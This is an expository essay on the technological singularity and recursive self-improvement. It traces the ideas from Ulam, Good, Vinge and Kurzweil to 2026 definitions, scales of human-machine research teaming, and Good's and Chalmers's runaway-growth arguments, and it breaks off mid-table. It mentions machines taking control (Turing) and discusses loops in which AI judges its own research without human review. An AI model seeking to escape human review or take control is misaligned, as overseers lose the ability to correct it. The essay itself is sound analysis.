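# Recursive self-improvement and the technological singularity: definitions, human-machine teams and machine-only acceleration

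## What "technological singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change faster than people can predict or control it. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Many writers expect this process to lead to a singularity. The idea of a singularity began as a remark about progress in general, without reference to thinking machines, while recursive self-improvement grew out of an argument about machines that design machines. Later authors combined the two ideas, and the combination now has several meanings. In 2026, some people hold that recursive self-improvement is already under way and others that it has not begun, though they often agree about the facts.

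### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the technological singularity usually start with *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. His one sentence on the subject doesn't mention machines or superhuman minds. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. That fits a breakdown of prediction better than growth to infinity, though nobody can now tell how technically the two men meant the term.

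Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matched a human baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a bigger and more economical machine. An "explosive" development in science would follow, by which he meant one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

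The widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether his premises support that conclusion is a separate question. In Good's account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine but don't design its successors: "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

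Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, combined the two lines of thought. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* page traces the modern usage to his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which predicted that people would soon build minds superior to their own and likened that change to the middle of a black hole, where no observer can see in. His complaint was partly professional, since a novelist could no longer extrapolate sensibly to an interstellar future. A decade later, an essay that came out of his talk at a NASA symposium spread the term. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) attributed the singularity to the creation of minds smarter than human ones, by AI or one of several other routes, and described it as the point where people must discard their old models. Smarter minds would speed up progress, which would include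 making still smarter minds in even less time. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge knew about Ulam's sentence and distinguished his own idea of the singularity from it. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, he wrote, accelerating technology would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

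The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea somewhat closer again to ordinary progress. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, described a future period in which change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". In his account, this change comes from a long exponential trend in information technology, in which each advance supplies better tools for making the next. He estimated that the pace of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. He also expected people to merge with their machines until no distinction between the two remained. He dated the singularity to around 2045 and kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

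A pure exponential curve has no point at which growth turns explosive, though Kurzweil described such a stage and called it the "knee of the curve". Rescaling the axes moves the bend in the graph. If growth is exponential, a singularity in Kurzweil's sense has to be the point where people can no longer keep up, which depends on human abilities. He came close to granting this when he wrote that the break would appear from the standpoint of unenhanced biological humans.

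### Three schools and where they conflict

By 2007, the word "singularity" had so many meanings that it annoyed some of the people who used it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and its risks, sorted the discussion into three schools in an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings. One almost reverses the common usage by defining the singularity as the inflexion point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg also found three main groupings, much the same as Yudkowsky's.

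The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up and people who judge by the recent past underestimate what is coming. The strong form of this view adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology produces better brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of this claim is that the future after that point is wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being equally smart, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing at its level.

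Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which argues that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this argument, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before meeting a physical limit. In Yudkowsky's own illustration, humans with brain-computer interfaces use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The definition of such a loop does not exclude people, although most later retellings leave them out.

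Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. The forecaster assumes that the curve stays smooth after smarter-than-human minds take over the design work. Believers in the intelligence explosion reject this assumption, because progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The forecaster also assumes that people living now can predict what those minds will do, which the event horizon claim rules out.

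The event-horizon definition conflicts only with Kurzweil's claims about what happens after the singularity, such as his claim that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain. Under that definition, nobody can forecast what lies past the horizon, but a forecaster can still estimate when it will come, as Vinge did by extrapolating the steady growth of computer hardware. Kurzweil answers that people will come to understand the world after the singularity as they merge with their technology. Even if he is right, that future understanding doesn't help an unenhanced reader judge the forecast today.

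### Four claims inside one word

The schools use the word "singularity" to make four claims, each about a different kind of thing. One is that machines improve themselves, which is a process. Another is that they reach greater-than-human intelligence, which is a level of ability. The third is that prediction fails, which is a fact about observers, and the fourth is that growth becomes infinite, which is a property of an equation.

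Any of these can occur without the rest. AI systems could keep improving their successors by smaller and smaller amounts and level off before passing human ability. People could build a superhuman machine themselves and then find that neither they nor the machine could make a better one. Prediction can fail without any superhuman mind, which seems to be what von Neumann meant. Vinge's singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence and a failure of prediction, with self-improvement as the likely consequence, but it does not require an infinity.

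The association of "singularity" with infinity has caused the most confusion. In mathematics, the function 1/x has a singularity at zero because 1/x grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. A model of growth has a singularity if the growing quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Exponential growth never does this, since something that doubles every year is still finite on any date. Kurzweil says in both books that he expects finite rates of change, and in the later one he calls the word a metaphor. Sandberg complained that people who took it literally had dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that AI capability will become infinite. Modellers typically expect an equation with a singularity to stop matching reality some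 time before the date of the singularity, but think it useful until then.

Even so, the strict sense has entered technical vocabulary. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good used the term more loosely, to mean a runaway that leaves human intelligence far behind. An economist who writes that no intelligence explosion will occur may therefore be ruling out only the infinite kind, and not a very fast but finite runaway.

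### How people make and improve an AI system

Judging whether an AI is improving AI requires some idea of how AI systems are made. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by having the network predict what comes next in a piece of text, then adjusting them slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training, called reinforcement learning, gives the system tasks and rewards it for success.

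In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry that builds these tasks. A company hires an expert in, say, buying foreign firms with borrowed money, and the expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy these simulated workplaces by the thousand. AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a job on their own, have begun to help build them, for instance by interviewing the expert.

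AI progress depends on compute, data, labour and algorithms. Developers use compute, or computing power, to train the final system, to run experiments that show which ideas work, and to run finished systems, some of which now act as research assistants. Data is what the network learns from, and labour is the people who do the research and engineering. Algorithms are the training methods and the design of the network. Better algorithms need less compute to reach the same ability, so researchers say they have higher algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of this, the training time a network needs to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

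In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the daily work at their company, which makes the Claude models, into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Ideas that change the whole approach, such as the Transformer network design behind all current leading models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

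AI can contribute to this work in more ways than writing code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes AI that produces better code and designs, including chip designs, from AI that generates better data and from groups of AI agents that gain by dividing labour. These distinctions matter because a company could hand nearly all of its coding to AI and still rely on people to choose experiments.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

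Yudkowsky coined, or at least popularized, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in his 2001 writings. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, rather than its skill at some task. An AI that becomes better at AI research would qualify, but a program that teaches itself to play better chess would not, because playing better chess doesn't improve its ability to learn.

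Usage has since broadened. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, found "self-improvement" applied to systems that revise an answer before giving it, models trained on data they generated themselves, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising an answer does not change the model that wrote it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) excludes that case by requiring that the system keep its modifications and use the revised version of itself in the next round of improvement.

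Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ most over how much of the work humans can do. Ord's definition covers anything from humans doing almost all of it to AI doing all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may grow explosively or soon stop. He mentions some minor early examples of partial automation. Researchers used AI to find better optimisation methods for training neural networks in 2016, and to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic operation in those networks, in 2022. On this definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for a decade. So broad a definition avoids arguments about a threshold, but the term then doesn't indicate how fast AI is improving. Cunningham and his co-authors raise a related worry about definitions that only require a technology to contribute to its own improvement.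 Almost any technology in human history fits that description, including a blacksmith's hammer, which helps to make better hammers.

Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". Press coverage tends to use the term similarly. In the NPR radio report *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?* (Donevan, Detrow and Yu, 2026), it refers to AI models developing better ones without human involvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a position between this and Ord's. It accepts that recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents and automated tests working together, and reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI that does much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with limited human direction. It adds that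 anyone who uses that label must specify how much people still do and at which points. That seems the most useful requirement in this literature, since readers can't learn those details from the word "autonomous" alone.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as purely structural, meaning that AI research produces AI, which is then used in AI research. No single machine has to persist through the process or work on itself.

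Cunningham and colleagues find "recursive self-improvement" used so inconsistently that they replace it with four narrower terms. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and AI has had such loops for a long time. R&D automatability means that AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Even then, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slowness to change. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can keep progress speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. The fourth term is an intelligence explosion of the infinite sort.

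The important distinction is between automatability and acceleration. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or because a scarce input such as compute may limit progress. Full automation is also not required, since the human workforce in these models stays constant and need not shrink to zero. A fixed team of people working with ever better AI could in principle produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

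An example shows how far the definitions diverge. Suppose an AI writes 80 per cent of its successor's code, while people write the rest, choose the goals and judge the results. This is close to a real case, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase.

| Definition | Does the example qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: inclusive recursive self-improvement | Yes | AI does some of the work of building better AI |
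| Yudkowsky, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports him | Depends | Whether the successor is better at improving AI |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: autonomous recursive self-improvement | Probably not | People still direct and evaluate the work |
| Anthropic: fully autonomous design of a successor | No | People still write code and set goals |
| Cunningham and colleagues: feedback loop | Yes | The AI's output goes into the next AI |
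| The same: R&D automatability | Unknown | Whether AI could match the researchers at equal cost, whoever does the work now |
| The same: self-sustaining acceleration | Unknown | Whether progress would keep speeding up with staff and compute held fixed |
| The same: intelligence explosion | Unknown | Whether capability would reach infinity by a finite date |

The three unknowns arise because the share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to its share of the work. Suppose that writing code takes up half the effort that goes into a new model, and that the AI writes the headline 80 per cent of the code in no time. Then 60 per cent of the original effort remains, and the whole project runs about 1.7 times as fast. If coding took up only a fifth of the effort, 84 per cent would remain, and the project would run about 1.2 times as fast.

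## Who does the improving: merged minds, human-machine teams, or machines alone

The people who first proposed improvement loops disagreed about who would be in them. Some wanted a person with better tools, others wanted a person joined to a machine, and Good expected a machine that no longer needed people. They also proposed improving different things, such as a researcher's working methods, a computer's design or the human brain. Who drives each improvement and what it changes are separate questions, but together they largely determine how fast a loop can run, because its slowest part limits its speed.

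### People with better tools

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, and then needed only seconds to find what he wanted to know.

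Licklider proposed dividing the work between people and computers. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle the rare situations that the programs didn't cover. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and do other clerical work between decisions. He compared the partnership to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, since the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food.

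Even if a computer instantly did the clerical work that took up 85 per cent of Licklider's time, he would work less than seven times as fast, and a better computer would not raise that limit. The figure comes from one man's diary, which is thin evidence, and Licklider hoped he wasn't typical. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a computer might change what he attempted as well as how quickly he finished it. This is a single gain rather than a self-improving loop, because the partners work on science in general and don't have to produce a better computer.

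Licklider conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone and argued only that the partnership would last for a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. By his reckoning, that left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also described a less appealing arrangement, "humanly extended machines", in which designers had aimed for full automation and people stayed on to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

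In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed that researchers improve the tools and methods they used in their own research. He treated human intellect as a system of brain, language, tools and methods, and thought that people could redesign everything except the brain. His research programme would start by helping computer programmers. One of his nine reasons was that the researchers would do a lot of programming themselves, so anything they built would speed up their next round of work. He recommended giving four to six people the job of finding better ways to do that same job. If they had no obvious gains after a year or so, they should start to use more formal scientific methods. His laboratory later made using its own inventions in its work a basic strategy.

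Engelbart's loop improves tools and working methods, and each round lasts as long as people need to think of a tool, build it and learn to use it. He saw this as an advantage because nobody had to wait for smarter computers or for an explanation of how the brain works. To illustrate the gain he expected, he invented a worker who did a day's work in an hour and so reviewed his plans hourly instead of daily. Over an eight-hour day that is an eightfold gain, close to the ceiling in Licklider's diary, though Engelbart's figure was fictional. He also insisted that people contribute most to complex work when they are free to change their minds at almost any point. They would lose that freedom if the loop ran much faster than they could review it.

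### Vinge's routes and Kurzweil's merger

In 1993, Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Developers might build a superhuman AI. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. A person might become so closely linked to a computer that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, a term that now usually covers biology too, and thought they were probably much easier than AI. He argued that human beings already embody solutions to the hardest problems, whereas the builders of a machine mind would have to figure out what people really are and then build all of that into a machine.

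Progress in AI has since weakened that premise, because developers built today's systems without first explaining the human mind. The argument also concerns only how hard it is to reach a superhuman level. An amplified person might get there first but then improve more slowly than a machine, because part of the system would still be a brain.

Vinge's examples show how slowly the human part of a human-machine team might improve. He suggested human-computer chess teams, displays that let a person's intuition steer a computer's search, and decision software that both gives guidance to its user and takes it. These projects would change only software, so new versions could follow quickly. Direct links to the brain were harder. He thought that 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that the optic nerve might carry about a million, but only if surgeons could place a web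 of electrodes very precisely. He suggested adding a fast channel, beyond those the brain already has, while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. In people, each generation of improvement would take decades, since each improved designer would have to grow up before designing the next.

Networks of people avoid that delay, but Vinge (2010) pointed out in *The Technological Singularity* that the human side of a network can't exceed a few billion people, however good the connections, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". If only the machine side can keep growing, a network that improves for long enough becomes mostly machine. By then he had added another route, Digital Gaia, in which sensors and processors spread through everyday objects. He expected all the routes to develop together and affect one another.

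Vinge still saw a reason to prefer amplification, suggesting in a talk (Vinge, 2005) that it might let researchers keep up with events close to the runaway, even if it did not slow the transition. A later section considers whether amplified people would understand what was happening. Vinge was less sure that amplification was safe. In 1993 he had written that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression that a machine built from nothing might lack. He proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

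Kurzweil described a loop that begins with ordinary engineering in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of laws proposed by scientists and other thinkers. He observed that engineers designed the first computers on paper and workers assembled them by hand. By 2004, engineers used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the result with some human guidance. He expected the acceleration to continue after technology took "full control of its own progression". Up to this point, his account could describe machines working alone.

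In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far exceed it, partly because machines can share knowledge instantly. People would take part through microscopic intelligent robots in their brains, which would merge human and machine thinking. According to a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), this merger will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045.

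If that figure is right, and the brain itself stays much as it is, the biological part supplies about one billionth of the merged mind's intelligence. The speed of further improvement then depends almost entirely on the machine part, unless every decision has to pass through the brain. Vinge, paraphrasing the science fiction writer David Brin, imagined the computer providing processing power and the organic part providing desires and aims. In such a mind, the machine part would do the research and the person would still decide what it is for. Kurzweil's merger is therefore more about whom the intelligence belongs to than about what does the research.

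### Machines alone

In the machine-only versions, a program may rewrite itself, a system may design a separate successor, or a population of systems may divide the work. The best-known formal proposal for a self-rewriting program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *From AGI to ASI* notes two difficulties. The program needs complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. These theorems show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine could miss a good change because no proof of its value exists, or because the search for one takes too long. Working self-improving programs test whether a change is an improvement instead of proving it.

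A system that designs its successor has to wait for experiments to show which design is worth training, and then for the training itself. According to *From AGI to ASI*, digital researchers could think far faster than people and still have to wait for those experiments, which tend to get larger as the field advances. If the successor needs better chips, the system also has to wait for a factory to make them. Faster thinking shortens these waits only if it leads to smaller or fewer experiments.

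A population of AI systems can run as many experiments at once as its compute allows. It may also avoid some of the friction in human organisations, since its members can exchange information at very high bandwidth. The head of a company made up of such systems could in effect talk to every employee, and would need fewer layers of management. But human groups also benefit from the diversity of their members, and nobody yet knows how much diversity a thousand copies of one model can provide.

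*From AGI to ASI* names its three kinds of improvement after the ways in which human abilities grew:

- Genetic improvement changes the code or the hardware design, and so changes how efficiently a system turns data and compute into ability.
- Memetic improvement, the counterpart of human culture, leaves the design alone and adds reusable products such as proofs, software tools, notes and training examples. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go in this way. It searched for better moves than its network would have chosen, trained the network on them and repeated the process, with a fixed design throughout.
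- Cooperative improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources for the group to reinvest. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

Genes change slowly in people, so most of the recent growth in human abilities has come from culture and the division of labour. An AI system can edit its own code quickly and precisely, so genetic improvement might matter far more for machines. Cooperative improvement has hardly begun among machines, because today's groups of AI agents gain mostly by working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial. All three kinds of improvement can also involve people. For example, when a researcher writes a tool that helps both colleagues and AI agents, a mixed team has made a memetic improvement.

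### Whose judgement steers the loop

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, classify several hundred papers on self-improving AI by the two questions in their title. They write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), Φ(k)]

Here X(k) is whatever the process changes at round k, Φ(k) is the feedback on performance, and I(k) is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and selects which to keep. X may be a single answer, the network itself, the tasks the network practises on, the harness (the software around the network that supplies its memory, tools and working procedures) or even the improver.

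In most systems, I stays the same from one round to the next, so the agent improves but its rate of improvement has no reason to rise. Much like Yudkowsky, Liu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a process that also revises I and then uses the revised version. Even then, a better agent is not necessarily a better improver. To find out whether it is, a researcher has to give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, and compare how much progress each makes.

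Their other question, who drives the improvement, concerns the source of the feedback. Feedback may come from people who rate the results, from the environment, as when code passes or fails a test, or from another AI that acts as a judge. The most autonomous kind of feedback revises its own standards as the system changes. Driving an improvement in this sense is different from doing the work, so an account of who does the improving has to identify both who produces the changes and who judges them. For example, an AI may write every line of a new version while the developers use human ratings to decide whether to keep it, or a person may write a change by hand that is kept only if it passes an automatic test.

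Salvaggio makes the question of what the "self" is more concrete with an observation from a technical paper, that every improvement loop depends on some signal that can replace human judgement. Code and many mathematical problems provide such a signal, since code, for example, either runs correctly or fails. There is no equally clear signal for whether a research question is promising. On this view, how much of an AI system can improve itself depends on how many of its tasks have a good automatic substitute for a human judge.

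He supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind other people's unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the people who had submitted the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the experimental machinery but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an approach had failed. *From AGI to ASI* raises a similar worry, which it calls the evaluation problem. If feedback can't keep pace with ability, improvement may stall or reverse.

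Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker, because agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. The comparison fits agents that learn only from one another's writing. It fits AI research less well, since every training run adds information from outside the loop about whether the new method worked. Agents that keep trying similar ideas would still waste many of those runs. The experiment with the NeurIPS questions is better evidence, although it covers only models from one summer.

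### A society of people and machines

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single machine that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together and owed little to individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

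Evans and his two co-authors see the same pattern in current AI. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A study that two of the three wrote with other researchers found that such models conduct something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from several points of view, although their developers had rewarded them only for accuracy. When the researchers strengthened this conversation, accuracy improved. AI agents can also copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. Evans and his co-authors expect people to join such groups in many arrangements, which they call "centaurs". One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or large numbers of both might work together in shifting mixtures.

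The historical argument is a good reason to expect many minds instead of one, but a weaker reason to expect human minds among them. A million AI copies would also be a society, and the debate inside a reasoning model has no human participants. The forecast is that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. One trillion agents would be 125 for every person, so most exchanges would probably be between machines.

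Evans and colleagues base their claim that "humans remain in the loop" mainly on a political principle, which they trace to the founders of the United States. They argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, so people and AI systems should check each other through institutions with defined roles, much as judges and juries do. They want as much effort to go into building those institutions as into building the agents. Their argument would hold even if a loop without people ran faster, so a society that followed their advice might deliberately accept a slower loop.

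### A scale from human-only to machine-only research

Most real cases lie between a person working alone and a machine working alone, so names for the steps in between are useful. Suppose a researcher is looking for a faster way to train a neural network, and each attempt takes ten working days. The researcher spends two days thinking of a method, three writing the code and one adjusting its settings. A test run then takes three days of computer time, and judging the result takes another day. For simplicity, suppose also that any work an AI takes over needs no time.

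| Step | What people do | What machines do | Days per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Think of the method, write the code, adjust the settings, judge the result | Carry out the test run | 10 |
| Tool-assisted | Everything except adjusting the settings | A search program also tries settings within limits that people choose | 9 |
| AI-assisted | Think of the method and judge the result | An AI also writes the code on request | 6 |
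| Human-directed | Set the target and judge each result | AI agents think of methods, code them and test them | 4 |
| Human-backed | Set the target and help when the agents get stuck | AI agents also judge results and choose what to try next | 3, plus any wait for help |
| Machine-only | Nothing | AI agents also set the target, and use the new method to train their successor | 3 |

The four middle steps are forms of human-machine teaming. Tool-assisted research is old, and *From AGI to ASI* counts automatic adjustment of settings among the weak improvement loops already running. The AI-assisted step is close to Licklider's partnership, and the human-backed step is his humanly extended machine. Kurzweil's merged mind does not fit in the table, because the table works only if an observer can tell the person's contribution from the machine's.

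Moving from human-backed to machine-only research barely shortens a single attempt. The three days of computing remain whether or not a person is on call, so even machine-only research is only a little more than three times as fast as human-only research. When the agents make many attempts at once, however, human review can become the bottleneck. With enough compute for 300 simultaneous test runs, 100 attempts finish each day on average. In human-directed research, a person has to spend a day judging each attempt, so a company with ten reviewers gets through ten a day and leaves nine-tenths of its capacity idle. In human-backed research, if the agents need help with one attempt in twenty, about five cases a day reach the reviewers, who can handle them easily. Most of the gain therefore comes when people stop judging every result, well before they are removed entirely.

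That gain depends on the agents judging correctly. Training methods are easier to judge than most targets, because a test run measures how long the network takes to reach a given accuracy. But a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one, and agents that relied only on small tests could approve a hundred useless methods a day. Other targets, such as making a model give wiser advice, have no comparable measurement. A company may therefore do machine-only research on its software settings while its researchers still choose which abilities the next model should have.

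## The argument that self-improvement leads to runaway growth

A company that hands its research on training methods to machines should get better methods sooner. This becomes runaway growth only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier or quicker that the process keeps speeding up. In 1965, Good argued that this would "unquestionably" happen once a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task. Most of the later dispute is about a step that his short argument leaves out.

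### Good's argument in steps

With the missing step put in at line 4, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. Each new machine can design a better one in turn, and the gains do not dwindle.
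5. So machine intelligence will run away and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good supplied every line except the fourth. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied part of that line in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it can design something better than the best machine people could have designed, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so every generation improves on the one before.

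That gives a gain at every step but doesn't specify how large it is, and an endless series of gains can add up to very little. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second half of line 4.

Line 3 has a smaller flaw. It compares the machine with "any person", but nobody designs a leading AI system alone, and a machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still do worse than a company of several thousand. The obvious fix is to run many copies of the machine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, estimates how many. If AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the compute of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. That would probably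 fix line 3, provided the copies can work together about as well as people do.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers built a longer version of the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In his notation, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the cleverest person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

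1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, or a little longer.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops a system from using its existing ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater, because the argument would then amount only to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

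Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. But in 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years.

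The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't produce geniuses by doing it better. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's developers use machine learning and have been extending it for years, so this premise looks much safer now than in 2010.

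Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by adding a missing premise to Good's argument. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator (a person or a machine), and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers needs AI₁ to create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ to create an AI₃ in the same way, and so on. He therefore assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

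The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The argument also works with programming ability in place of a single quantity called intelligence, if better programmers can create systems that program better still. An explosion in programming ability would then bring an explosion in scientific ability only if the two rise together, and Chalmers regarded the extent of such links as an open question.

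### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers described one way proportionality might fail, in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares that pattern with a steady gain and two gentler declines. The starting level is 1, and AI++ is set at 100 for illustration, a multiple Chalmers also used.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 | In the long run |
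|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | No limit; passes 100 at generation 49 |
| 10%, 9.5%, 9.0% and so on, each gain 95% of the last | 2.2 | 6.0 | Never above about 7 |
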